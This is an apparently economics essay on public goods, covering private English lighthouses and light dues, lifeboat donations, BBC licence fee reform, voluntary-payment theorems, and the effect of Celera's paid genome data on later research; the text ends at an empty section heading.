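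A typical toll was a farthing or a halfpenny a ton, and foreign ships usually paid double. A British ship of 200 tons passing four lights, at a halfpenny a ton for each, would owe 400 pence, or £1 13s 4d (twelve pence to the shilling, twenty shillings to the pound).

A ship that used the lights but docked in another country never met an agent and paid nothing. Coase thought most of these ships were foreign, and asked what economists wanted a government to do about them. Britain could not tax a Norwegian ship on its way to Spain, and Norway had little reason to tax it on Britain's behalf.

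Unlike the gate across the village path, this method gave every ship the benefit of the light, and those that didn't pay faced legal action. Collecting the money was expensive. Joseph Hume, the radical MP who led the campaign against private lights, told Parliament that in 1833 the fourteen that remained cost £9,354 to maintain and that collecting the money for them cost £10,000, according to Hansard.

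Samuelson's worry about waste would have had some basis in the eighteenth century. In *Organizations and efficiency in public services*, Bogart, Dunn and colleagues cite an estimate that dues made up 4 to 7 per cent of the cost of a voyage in the coal trade, and report that some ships seem to have avoided small ports because of them. By the 1970s the problem had almost disappeared. Ships in the home trade paid for only their first ten voyages of the year and ships in foreign trade for their first six, so for most ships an extra voyage cost nothing in dues. Coase put total dues at £8.9 million a year, against roughly £1,400 million spent on running the ships that traded with Britain.

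### Who built the lights

Trinity House, a seamen's guild that Henry VIII chartered in 1514, was the obvious body to build lighthouses. It supported old and injured sailors, and from 1566 it had authority over seamarks. It wanted to be the only builder of lighthouses but was reluctant to spend its own money on them. In 1614, some 300 shipmasters, owners and fishermen asked it for lights at Winterton, in Norfolk, and it seems to have done nothing. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten.

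Private lighthouse builders took real risks. Henry Winstanley finished a lighthouse on the Eddystone rocks, fourteen miles off Plymouth, in 1699. He had spent £8,000 and taken in £4,000 when a storm swept the tower away in 1703, killing him and his keepers. Two other investors built a replacement by 1709. By then Trinity House had adopted a cheaper policy of obtaining the legal rights itself and leasing them to whoever would build. The new Eddystone builders got a 99-year lease at £100 a year and kept all the profits.

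By 1820, private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales. Trinity House was already taking lights over as the leases ran out. Taylor, in *Private Property, Public Interest, and the Role of the State*, attributes the change to growing trade and a more reliable lamp, which together had made lighthouses profitable and much less risky. He suspects that Trinity House acted more from self-interest than from public spirit.

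### Were the lights private?

Coase concluded that private enterprise could provide lighthouses and that the government had only established and enforced property rights. He saw collecting a toll as no different from collecting any other debt a shipowner owed a supplier. Hansen (2015) notes that the legal scholar David Van Zandt accepted most of this history but objected to sorting lights into public and private at all, because so many arrangements lay in between. Bertrand (2006) challenged Coase more directly in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*. In her account, the Crown fixed the dues, forced shipowners to pay them and could use fines or prison to support the lighthouse owners.

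The weak point in Coase's argument is his comparison of the toll with an ordinary debt. Someone who owes a baker money has agreed to buy bread, but a captain who passed a light owed the toll whether or not he wanted the light, and the patent stopped anyone from building a rival light nearby. This looks more like a small tax that the Crown handed to a private collector. But the owners risked their own money, and only users paid. Coase's evidence therefore refutes Samuelson's claim that nobody could build a lighthouse for profit, and it fits Mill's sentence quite well, since Mill allowed for a compulsory levy.

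The best evidence on whether anyone could have provided lights without compulsory dues comes from a ship. *The lightship in economics* (Candela and Geloso, 2018) describes how David Avery and Robert Hamblin, a barber turned shipmaster, moored a vessel with lanterns on its mast at the Nore, a sandbank at the mouth of the Thames, in 1731. Their patent covered an invention and gave them no power to levy dues, so they left parchments in coffee-houses and taverns where shipowners could sign up to pay sixpence a voyage for a ship under 100 tons and up to 1s 6d for one over 200.

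Trinity House asked the Crown to cancel the patent two months after the first advertisement. Private lighthouse owners joined the complaint, but the Admiralty, which thought the light useful, refused to join. The Crown cancelled the patent in 1732. The lightship stayed, and in 1733 Avery took a lease from Trinity House at £100 a year.

Candela and Geloso estimate that the ship cost £298 to £345 a year to run, in 1832 prices, and would have earned about £675 if every vessel in their count had paid. Payment from about half of them would therefore have covered its running costs. They also estimate that fitting out Avery and Hamblin's two ships, the first of them smaller, cost a further £2,800 or so, which would have taken around eight years to recover even if every vessel had paid. But the earnings estimate leaves out small craft and money that subscribers paid in advance. The clerk of Trinity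 House, a hostile witness, admitted that some coastal traders had paid, and Avery and Hamblin were planning more lightships, which suggests that they expected a profit.

I think this shows that some shipowners would pay voluntarily for a light, but not that enough of them would have kept paying for decades. The Nore was also unusually favourable, because so many of the ships that passed it were bound for London. Much of the coast had no single port where a lighthouse owner could find his customers. *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?*, a later article, goes further and argues that lighthouses were both rivalrous and excludable, partly because they complemented services such as pilotage and docking.

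Harbour authorities did sell lights in this way, charging each arriving ship one duty for lights, piers and docks together. By 1834 they ran 55 lights. Bogart and colleagues found that these cost much less to maintain per mile of visibility than other lights of similar age and location, but that they stood closer to ports, were less visible and often operated only part of the time. Bundling seems to have worked for guiding ships into harbour, but it gave nobody a reason to light a remote headland.

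In *The Market and the Lighthouse*, the historian Erik Lindberg accepts part of Coase's case, crediting him with showing that private parties could provide lights and that economists should study how real institutions work. But his study *The Swedish lighthouse system 1650–1890* (2015) found that private lights in Sweden, which were also funded by harbour dues, played only a marginal role, and that merchants were willing to pay taxes for public ones. The English system was one of several possible arrangements, and other countries lit their coasts without it.

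### A few owners and many shipowners

The patents became valuable because the toll stayed fixed while trade grew. Foreign trade entering London rose from 157,035 tons in 1702 to 620,845 in 1794. At a constant toll per ton, a light on that route would have earned nearly four times as much, and almost all of the increase would have been profit because an extra ship costs a lighthouse nothing. According to Hume, the fourteen private lights took in £79,676 in 1833 and left a surplus of £60,322 for "twelve or thirteen individuals", nearly £5,000 each. He called the leases a means of "plundering the public".

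Bogart and colleagues found that Trinity House charged an average toll of 0.39 pence a ton at its lights in about 1832, while private owners charged 0.67. After they adjusted for location and age, Trinity House's tolls were still lower by a third or more. Defenders of private provision can reply that the patents shut out competitors, so the high tolls reflect monopoly rather than private ownership itself. The comparison can't test this, because none of the private owners in it faced open competition.

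Economists call this kind of outcome capture: an institution meant to serve everyone comes to serve a narrow group. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A group's shared interest is itself a public good for its members, because each of them benefits from a successful campaign whether or not he helped to pay for it. One member will pay for the whole campaign alone if

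$$sV > C,$$

where $V$ is what the group stands to gain, $s$ is that member's share and $C$ is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose that defending the patents cost £1,000 in petitions and lawyers. A holder with £5,000 a year at stake would defend them even if he had to pay it all himself. Suppose too that 5,000 shipowners bore the £60,000 equally, at £12 each. Fighting the patents would be well worth £1,000 to them as a group, but none of them would spend £1,000 to save £12 a year. They would have to collect contributions, and would face the same free-rider problem as the villagers collecting for their lamps.

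At the Nore, much as Olson would expect, the few existing owners joined Trinity House in opposing a newcomer whose lower charges would have helped thousands of ships. The Crown also had a stake, since it had used grants of lighthouse rights as patronage and, according to Hume, had received £100,000 from the leases. Hume complained that ministers had kept renewing the leases after declaring that they never would.

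Yet the shipowners won in the end. Taylor describes how, in the hard years after the wars with France, they and the merchants pressed Parliament to cut the dues, and committees investigated the lights in 1822 and 1834. Hume, who chaired the second committee, did much of the work that no single shipowner had reason to do. Olson's argument explains the long delay better than it explains the eventual reform, though it also helps explain the reform's terms.

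The 1836 Act gave Trinity House power to buy every private light in England, with a jury to set the price if the two sides couldn't agree. The owners got just under £1,200,000, about twenty years of their surplus. Spurn cost £330,000, the Smalls £170,000 and Tynemouth £125,000. The owner of the Skerries light, off Anglesey, refused to name a figure and died before the negotiations ended. According to The World Lighthouse Hub, a jury awarded his heirs £444,984 in July 1841, and the light still made a huge profit after Trinity House halved its toll.

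The owners had a case for compensation. Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, told Hume that it would be unfair to legislate about private property without consulting the owners. Some had presumably bought their rights at a price that already reflected the future profits, so the original grantee's family had received the windfall and the current owner was earning an ordinary return. Gordon Tullock later called this a transitional gains trap. Such a privilege is hard to abolish fairly because the people who would lose it may never have gained much from it.

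The shipowners paid the compensation, because Trinity House borrowed the money against future dues. Coase reports that the dues did not fall until after 1848, when Trinity House had repaid the loans. Bogart and colleagues found that tolls fell noticeably between 1820 and 1834, under the threat of reform, and hardly at all between 1834 and 1844. Parliament's threat seems to have lowered tolls more than buying out the owners did at first.

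Trinity House had its own surplus, about £40,500 in 1834, which it spent largely on pensions for old sailors and their families. Thomson doubted that anyone could get the shipowners who paid for the pensions to petition against them. Hume objected to the principle, and the government ended the practice in 1853. In 1898 Parliament stopped charging ships for each light they passed. Since then, ships calling at a British port have paid a charge based on their tonnage into a General Lighthouse Fund.

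Light dues are now a tax on a group of users, and Coase defended them over general taxation as a way to pay for the lights. A committee of shipowners, underwriters and shippers reviews the lighthouse budget, and because shipping bears the cost, it has reason to ask for a new light only if the light is worth having. Olson's reasoning supports Coase, since shipping firms have enough at stake to watch the spending, while a taxpayer who paid a few pence a year would not.

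### Lifeboats

The Royal National Lifeboat Institution, a charity founded in 1824, runs most of the lifeboats around Britain and Ireland. Most of its crew members are volunteers, and its money comes mainly from gifts and legacies.

A lifeboat isn't a public good in the way that a lighthouse is, because it can attend only one wreck at a time and its crew could in principle refuse to save people who won't pay. But a captain on a sinking ship would promise to pay anything, and hardly anybody wants the crew to leave the poor to drown. Everyone shares the knowledge that someone will go out, which makes rescue a moral public good, an outcome that many people want for moral reasons and enjoy whoever pays for it.

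In the 1850s and 1860s the charity took a government grant, then gave it up. The usual explanation is that the grant drove donors away. A passage quoted in Knowledge Problem's *The Lighthouse In Economics* puts the loss at £1 10s in private subscriptions for every £1 of government money. The passage gives no source for the figure, and subscriptions could have fallen for other reasons, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

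The figure would be surprising if it were right. Donors who cared only about the number of boats would cut their gifts by at most £1 for each £1 of grant, since a £1 cut would leave the number unchanged. A larger fall in gifts would mean the grant had changed what people thought of the charity. They may have felt it had become a branch of government and no longer needed them.

It is less clear why rescue attracts gifts and lights do not. Part of the reason is that the government sets the dues to cover the cost of the lights, so a gift of £1,000 to the lighthouse fund would eventually reduce the dues by £1,000. Shipping companies would save money, but the coast would be no better lit. People did give to lights before there were dues. Candela and Geloso mention hermits and religious orders who kept lights going without seeking a profit.

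There are only conjectures about why people give more readily to lifeboats than to lighthouses. A lifeboat rescues particular people, whose names appear in the newspapers, while nobody can identify the sailors a lighthouse has saved. Volunteers who risk their lives may also make others feel that they ought to contribute. Families in fishing towns could expect to need the boat themselves one day, which would make their gifts closer to insurance than to charity. Taxes can also pay for rescue, as they do in the United States, where the Coast Guard does much of the same work.

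## The BBC: a compulsory licence fee or a subscription

British households fund the BBC, the national broadcaster, through a television licence fee. A household needs a licence if anyone in it watches anything on iPlayer, the BBC's online service, or watches or records live television on any channel, even if they never watch the BBC. The government sets the fee, which has been £180 a year since April 2026.

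The licence fee combines taxation and exclusion. It is compulsory and set by the government, like a tax, but it falls only on users, like a toll. The broadcast signal is not scrambled, so households without a licence can still receive it. Instead, the fee is enforced by the threat of prosecution, with a fine of up to £1,000. The BBC's collectors pay the money into the government's main account, and the culture department gives a matching sum back to the BBC as a grant.

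The fee doesn't closely match use of the BBC. A household that watches only live football on another channel owes the full £180, while one that only listens to BBC radio and reads the BBC's website owes nothing, although the fee pays for both services.

### Fewer payers at a higher price

According to the BBC's *Television Licence Fee Trust Statement* (2026), the licence fee raised £3,879 million in the year to March 2026. This was 0.9 per cent more than the year before, because a 2.9 per cent rise in the fee, to £174.50, outweighed a fall of 587,000 in paid licences, to 22.0 million. After inflation, licence fee income was £1.2 billion lower in 2024–25 than in 2017.

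At the end of the year, 23.25 million licences were in force, including free ones, down from 26.2 million in 2017–18. According to informitv's *Television licences down by half a million* (2026), fewer than 80 per cent of homes now pay, compared with 90 per cent five years ago and over 95 per cent ten years ago.

Some of these households have stopped watching live television and no longer need a licence. Others watch without one. The BBC estimates evasion by using a panel of 7,000 households to work out how many homes and businesses need a licence, then subtracting the licences in force. The estimate for 2025–26 was 11.93 per cent, or about £525 million in lost income. This was slightly lower than the year before, mainly because fewer people were watching live television, so some households that would have counted as evaders no longer needed a licence.

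About 3.7 million homes and businesses have declared that they don't need a licence, and BBC research in 2024 suggested that around half of them were watching anyway. Those watching without a licence are doing what the keen villagers would have done by claiming not to care about the lamps.

Collecting the fee cost £190.5 million, or 4.9 per cent of income, up from 4.3 per cent a year earlier. Private lighthouse owners in 1833 spent a larger share, about an eighth of their takings, on collection. Enforcing the fee also burdens the people caught evading it. The BBC's 221 visiting officers made 1.84 million visits in the year, and courts convicted 16,489 people of evasion in 2025, about 9,000 fewer than in 2024. Women made up 73 per cent of those prosecuted. A review for the BBC attributed this to women being more likely to live alone, to be at home when an officer calls and to be short of money.

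### Samuelson against Minasian

Paul Samuelson pointed out in the 1950s that a scrambler would let a television station charge its viewers, but that this would not turn a programme into an ordinary private good. He objected to charging for television, as he did with lighthouses, because it wastefully turns away people who would cost nothing to serve.

Jora Minasian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, challenged this in a 1963 paper. In *Television Pricing and the Theory of Public Goods*, Minasian (1964) focused on the earlier decision of which programmes to make. Studios, actors and airtime are scarce even if viewing isn't, and without prices nobody learns which programmes are worth the resources they use. Samuelson (1964) replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Law and Economics* with *Public Goods and Subscription TV*.

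Suppose two programmes cost £10 million each. Eight million people would watch the first and value it at £1 each, and one million would watch the second and value it at £12 each. Only the second is worth making, since it is worth £12 million to its viewers and the first is worth £8 million. Audience figures favour the first by eight to one because, like a majority vote, they count people without measuring how much each one cares. A station that could charge viewers would discover how much they value each programme.

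Both economists had a point, because Samuelson's argument applies to a programme that already exists and Minasian's to one that nobody has made yet. A price high enough to pay for programmes will usually turn some viewers away, so a broadcaster has to accept some waste of one kind or the other.

### What a BBC subscription would cost

If the BBC became a subscription service, needed the same £3,879 million and lost half of today's payers, the remaining 11 million households would each have to pay about £353 a year, or £29 a month. If only 8 million stayed, the price would be £485 a year. The 22 million paid licences cover just under 80 per cent of homes, which implies about 28 million homes in all. Charging every home would cut the price to about £139, before any exemptions.

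| Who pays | Paying households | Yearly price for the same income |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's payers | 11 million | £353 |
| Today's payers | 22 million | £176 |
| Every home | about 28 million | £139 |

Nobody knows how many households would stay at £353, and the calculation ignores the savings on enforcement and the cost of running subscriptions. As with the village and its costly gate, there might be no price that would raise enough. A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, concluded that a full subscription would bring in too little, according to Radio World's *Lords Report Rejects End for BBC License Fee*.

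The waste Samuelson described could be large. If the 11 million households that left valued the BBC at £100 a year on average, they would lose £1.1 billion each year, and the BBC would save almost nothing by turning them away. But the licence fee has the same fault on a smaller scale. A family that values live television at £50 a year has to pay £180, break the law or do without. Only a charge that people owe whether or not they watch, such as a household tax, avoids this.

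Minasian's argument supports a subscription less than one might expect. A single subscription to everything the BBC makes would show whether the whole package was worth £353 to a household, but not which programmes the household valued. Charging for each programme would reveal more about what viewers value, but would exclude more of them. A subscription would still be more informative than the present fee, because a household that gives up its licence must also give up live television on every other channel. A family that dislikes the BBC but loves live sport therefore keeps paying, and its dislike has no effect on the BBC's licence fee income.

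### Blocking the signal

A subscription also needs a way to keep non-payers out. Broadcasters usually do this through conditional access, encrypting their channels and giving each receiver a key that works only while the subscription lasts. On iPlayer, a login could do the same at little cost. Ordinary broadcast television is harder to restrict, because many British sets and boxes receive it through Freeview, a free service that uses a rooftop aerial, and cannot block a channel.

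The difficulty of excluding non-payers from BBC television was partly deliberate. The Register (2015) reported that Greg Dyke, a former director-general, had admitted that the BBC rushed to create Freeview so that homes would have boxes that could not turn its channels off. For the Ostroms' followers, this is a strong example of people making a good non-excludable. The MPs who noted Dyke's admission wanted the government to explore conditional access, partly because it would end prosecutions for non-payment, but they warned of significant costs.

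The equipment alone might be affordable. If each of 11 million subscribing households needed a £40 decoder, the decoders would cost £440 million, or £8 a year per household over five years. Homes with several televisions would need more. Radio would be a bigger problem, because existing radios cannot block a station. Television subscribers would have to pay for everyone's radio, or the BBC would have to fund it some other way.

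Moving everything online would make it cheap to exclude people who don't pay, but it would also exclude some who are willing to. An earlier committee of MPs found that 1.8 million households could lose television if services went online, according to City AM's *Ministers ‘missed the boat’ over BBC licence fee reform, MPs warn*. Older people would have most to lose, because UK broadcasters' content makes up about 90 per cent of home viewing among people aged 75 and over, but less than 20 per cent among those aged 16 to 24. The BBC also gives 827,000 free licences to people over 75 on a low income, and would have to raise its price further to keep doing so.

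The technical barrier to subscription is falling as viewers leave broadcast television. *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (Communications and Digital Committee, 2026), which summarises a Lords committee's letter to the culture secretary, reports that broadcast television reached 92 per cent of people each week in 2015 and 54 per cent last year. This shift also makes the licence fee harder to collect, because a household that watches only on-demand programmes from services other than the BBC owes nothing.

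IEA (2016), an article from a free-market think tank, concluded that technology had turned television from a public good into a club good. Technology has made it possible to exclude viewers who don't pay, but this doesn't answer Samuelson's objection.

### What voluntary payment can achieve

Economists have since worked out how much any voluntary scheme could raise, however well designed. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990) studied goods from which nobody can be excluded. They assumed that people know only their own valuations, that one person's valuation reveals nothing about another's, and that anyone can refuse to take part. They also assumed that the cost per head stays the same as the population grows, and that some people value the good at less than that cost. Under these conditions, the chance of providing the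 good falls towards zero as the group grows, even if the good is almost certainly worth having.

The village shows why. Suppose each household has a 30 per cent chance of valuing the lamps at 30, and otherwise values them at 5, while the lamps cost 8 per household however large the village is. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the village builds them, and $\delta$ the amount by which one household raises that chance when it claims to be keen. A lukewarm household will pay at most $5\rho$ on average, or it would refuse to join. A keen one will pay at most $30\delta$ more than that, or it would pretend to be lukewarm. The average payment is therefore at most $5\rho + 9\delta$, and it has to cover an average cost of $8\rho$:

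$$8\rho \leq 5\rho + 9\delta, \quad \text{so} \quad \rho \leq 3\delta.$$

In a large group one household's claim makes hardly any difference, so $\delta$ is tiny. With 100 households $\delta$ is at most about 0.09, and the lamps are built at most about a quarter of the time. With a million households they are built at most roughly one time in 400, although they would nearly always be worth building.

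The BBC doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, since a programme costs the same however many people watch it. But one household among 28 million has practically no effect on whether a budget of £3.9 billion is met, so the same difficulty arises. The theorem also leaves out people who give because they want to. American public stations have depended more heavily on these donors since their federal funding ended.

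Exclusion changes the result, because a household that values the service but pretends not to can lose access. Peter Norman (2004), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, showed that in a large population, charging a fixed entry fee and admitting everyone who pays does nearly as well as the best possible voluntary scheme. He too assumed that valuations are private and independent, and also that they are spread fairly smoothly across the population.

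The smoothness matters because two tickets can do better than a single fee when households fall into two distinct groups, as they do in the original village. With exactly thirty keen households and a free gate, a single fee of 30 produces a net gain of 100. Selling the keen households a full ticket for 23.75, and the others a ticket for one evening in four at 1.25, raises exactly 800. Keen households gain 6.25 from either ticket, so they have no reason to switch, and the village's net gain rises to 187.50.

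Norman's theorem is a good argument for a plain subscription over more elaborate voluntary schemes, but not over a compulsory fee. Both theorems require that nobody ends up worse off by taking part, and a government can drop that requirement. A tax of 8 per household would give the village the full gain of 450, with seventy households each losing 3. Like those seventy, people who object to the licence fee often value the service at less than they are charged for it.

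### The charter review

The BBC's royal charter, which sets out its mission, expires at the end of 2027. In December 2025 the UK government published a Green Paper, or consultation document, on what should replace it. One option is advertising, either on some web pages and older programmes or on everything. This would keep the BBC free to watch but take money from commercial channels such as ITV and Channel 4, whose advertising market is already shrinking. The British Academy's *Submission to CMS Committee call for evidence on BBC Charter review inquiry* (2026) rejected advertising mainly for that reason.

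The BBC could also add a top-up subscription. It could charge for programmes more than a year old, or put much of its entertainment behind a paywall and keep news, factual and children's programmes available at no extra charge. This resembles the village's two tickets, and it would suit an audience that divides into enthusiasts and occasional viewers. The government is also considering a wider licence fee, different rates for different users, and a licence check on iPlayer. The check would block people without a licence, so enforcement would rely less on the threat of prosecution.

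The Green Paper ruled out a household tax, funding from general taxation and a levy on streaming companies, on the grounds that the licence fee is tried and tested. Enders Analysis' *BBC Charter Review* noted that many countries, particularly in Europe, have replaced their licence fees with state grants, an earmarked income tax or a charge on premises, and that none relies solely on subscription or advertising. The British Academy favours a flat household levy with discounts for people who can't afford it. Media Reform Coalition's *Response to the DCMS Green Paper consultation on BBC Charter Review* (2026) proposed collecting one through council tax, a local property tax.

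Few people now defend the fee as it stands. The BBC's director-general, Matt Brittin, told MPs in July 2026 that it was "a busted flush" (informitv, *Television licence is no longer fit for purpose*, 2026). He wants a system in which everyone pays. On 1 October, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, made up of MPs, recommended separating the fee from the television set, charging more people and lowering the price (Moss, *BBC licence fee costs should reduce and cover more than TV*, 2026). It thought a household levy would be difficult to introduce but said ministers should not have ruled it out entirely.

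In November the *Sunday Times* reported a proposal to make viewers of Netflix, Disney+ and similar services pay the £180 licence fee as well as their subscriptions. *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* (Priestley, 2026) takes its estimate of the extra income from Ampere Analysis, a research firm. The estimate looks high, because raising £1.6 billion at £180 each would take about 8.9 million extra payers, and only about six million homes don't pay now. It may also count future losses that a wider fee would prevent.

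*PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"* (Hibbs, 2026) reported on 1 December that more than 600,000 people had signed a petition against the idea. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, said people who would rather spend their money on Netflix than on the BBC should be free to do so. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided, but he said that everyone in the country benefits from the BBC and that people need trusted information more than they used to.

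Anyone who watches a live match on Netflix already needs a licence, so charging streaming viewers would be less new than opponents suggest, but it would weaken what remains of the link between paying for the BBC and using it. The proposal exempts YouTube and social media, so people could still avoid the fee by watching only those. People aged 16 to 34 already spend 43 per cent of their viewing time on video-sharing platforms, and the number of payers could start falling again. A household levy would prevent this and deter no one from watching, but nobody could then show dissatisfaction by stopping payment, a drawback that Minasian would have stressed.

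Burnham's argument works best for news. A person who never watches the BBC may still gain from living among better-informed voters, and no subscription could charge for that benefit. It is harder to see what they gain from a quiz show. Patten's distinction between essential and discretionary goods would support taxing everyone for the news and letting enthusiasts pay for the rest, much as the larger version of the top-up subscription would. But it is hard to decide where the line falls, and the Green Paper gives British dramas and the national teams' big matches as unclear cases. Entertainment may also bring people to the BBC who then stay for the news. If so, a paywall around the dramas would shrink the audience for the part that most deserves public money.

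## The human genome: free data against paid access

A broadcaster can scramble its signal so that only subscribers can receive it. Knowledge is harder to restrict, because one buyer can copy it for everybody else. It is therefore usually excludable only through legal protections, such as patents, copyrights and other intellectual property rights, or contracts that limit what buyers may do with it.

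Around 2000, a public project and a private company, Celera, both sequenced the human genome. The public project gave its data away, while Celera sold access. Because the two efforts overlapped, economists could measure the losses caused by Celera's restrictions.

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, and sequencing it means working out the order of its chemical letters. The human genome has about three billion of them. Researchers use a gene's sequence to study its role in disease, and laboratories can then develop genetic tests. Any number of researchers and laboratories can use the same sequence at once.

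### Two sets of rules

The Human Genome Project, which involved laboratories in six countries, began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's scientists agreed that large laboratories should put new stretches of sequence online, preferably every day, for anyone to use. Some of them disliked the idea, and one leading geneticist complained that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working properly.

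The funders required laboratories to release their data as a condition of their grants, and laboratories that refused risked losing their place in the project. Free access to the data therefore also depended on the threat of exclusion, which applied to the laboratories and never to users.

One aim of putting the sequences online was to prevent broad patents. American law allowed universities to patent what they discovered with federal money, so the NIH couldn't simply forbid such patents. But a patent must cover something new, and a sequence already online is no longer new.

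The drug company Merck also feared that other companies' patents on gene fragments would hold up its research, so in 1994 it agreed to pay a university team in St Louis to publish fragments within 48 hours. The team had released about 163,000 sequences by August 1995. Competitors could use them too, but Merck apparently expected to gain enough to justify paying the whole bill, which is Mancur Olson's condition for one member of a group to act alone.

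In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced the company that became Celera, which planned to sequence the genome in three years with backing from Perkin-Elmer, a maker of scientific instruments. *The Common Thread* (2002), by John Sulston, who led the British part of the public project, put the backing at $300 million or more. The Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998) put it at about $200 million, and reported that the Wellcome Trust had committed a similar sum to the public effort that month.

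Venter said Celera would release data every three months. When the public project's scientists objected, he told them that quarterly was "a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*).

Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Anyone could view Celera's data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, while universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Charging keen users more than others would also have suited the gatekeeper in the village.

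Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, but the public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera's terms bound only those who had agreed to them, so they stopped mattering for a gene once the public project had posted a free copy that anyone could use. Drug companies had known this would happen within about two years but paid anyway because, Venter said, they "didn't want to wait for it". *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (Morgan, 2011) reports that Celera eventually deposited its own sequence in GenBank, the free public database.

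### What the restrictions cost

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams measured the effect on later research. She compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6 per cent of those known, with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in the same year.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
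| Share with a known link to a trait or disease, even an uncertain one | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm, because Celera's genes were less promising on average. Part of the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Williams measured each gene's promise by the number of papers about it before 2001. Adjusting for this measure cut the gap in publications from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.4 percentage points to 1.4.

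Other differences between the genes might remain, so Williams turned to timing. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of Celera's genes in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. She compared each gene with itself, before and after its release, using the equation

$$y_{gt} = \delta_g + \gamma_t + \beta c_{gt} + \varepsilon_{gt}.$$

Here $y_{gt}$ is the research on gene $g$ in year $t$, and $c_{gt}$ is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 otherwise. $\delta_g$ accounts for everything about the gene that stays the same over time, including its medical importance, and $\gamma_t$ accounts for whatever affected all genes that year, such as research budgets. $\beta$ is the effect of the restriction, and $\varepsilon_{gt}$ is chance variation.

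A gene got 0.11 fewer publications a year while Celera held it, a drop equal to about 45 per cent of the average. It was also 8.3 percentage points less likely to have a known link to a trait. Publications jumped in the first year of free access and stayed at the higher level. Williams found no burst followed by a fall, which would have occurred if scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until the restriction ended.

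Her last test compared the genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. The amount of earlier research on a gene didn't predict which group it fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. Annual publications on the two groups soon converged, but the genes released in 2003 were still less likely to have a known link to a trait when the data ended in 2009. These results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

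Williams estimated that Celera's paid access reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent. Her evidence is stronger for research than for products, because she could observe diagnostic tests only as of 2009 and so couldn't relate them to when the data became free. She also calculated that Celera's genes would have had about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests if they had matched the public genes, but these figures use the unadjusted gap and are probably too high. If some scientists switched to other genes, total research fell by less than research on Celera's genes did.

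### Why a licence didn't solve the problem

In principle, Celera's terms should not have stopped any worthwhile project, because a company with a profitable idea could have offered Celera a share of the profits. Williams argues that such deals often failed, partly because of when the two sides negotiated.

Suppose a diagnostic test would cost $6 million to develop and bring in $10 million. If the developer negotiates a licence with Celera first, they have $4 million to divide, and an even split leaves the developer $2 million ahead. If it develops the test first, the $6 million is already spent, so they divide the full $10 million. The developer gets $5 million and loses $1 million overall. A developer that foresees this loss won't start. Celera's licences seem to have been negotiated mostly, if not always, after the research.

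Asking early is also risky, because the developer must reveal its idea to a company that makes genetic products itself and could copy it. Academic scientists had other doubts, and one told Williams she wasn't sure the terms allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students.

Celera could develop some products from its data itself, but its scientists couldn't think of every use that thousands of outsiders might find. The main difficulty with charging for knowledge is that the prospect of sales gives a company a reason to produce it, but a price, or just the need to ask permission, discourages people from exploring it. A seller can offer discounts to customers it knows about, but it can't offer them to people who haven't yet thought of a use for the knowledge.

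### Patents on genes

Bhaven Sampat and Williams reached a different result for patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented with unpatented genes would have made patents appear to encourage research. They instead compared genes in granted applications with genes in refused ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. Both methods suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation.

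This is surprising at first, because a patent is a stronger right than Celera's contract. A patent lasts about twenty years and binds everybody, including someone who sequences the gene independently. The contract bound only those who signed it, and Celera's advantage lasted two years at most.

But a patent application becomes public, and a scientist can read the sequence and start work without signing an agreement. The owner may never find out, and has little to gain from suing a university. Maxson Jones and colleagues mention a 1998 patent on gene fragments that caused little controversy, and cite the explanation that nobody enforced such patents against researchers. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to accept its terms before they saw any data. Scientists' access to data may matter more than their legal right to use it.

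Other evidence fits this explanation without proving it. In surveys that Williams cites, biomedical scientists changed their projects when they couldn't get data or materials. She also cites a study that found a 20 to 40 per cent rise in citations to papers on certain genetically engineered mice after the chemical company DuPont's restrictions on them ended.

The finding on patents has limits too, because comparing granted with refused applications can't detect scientists who stayed away as soon as a company applied. An average can also hide a few patents that did harm, since a company that enforces its patent on a gene may become the only seller of tests for it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent natural DNA sequences, while Britain and the European Union still allow patents on isolated ones, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in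 genomic-related health research*.

### Whether Celera hastened the public project

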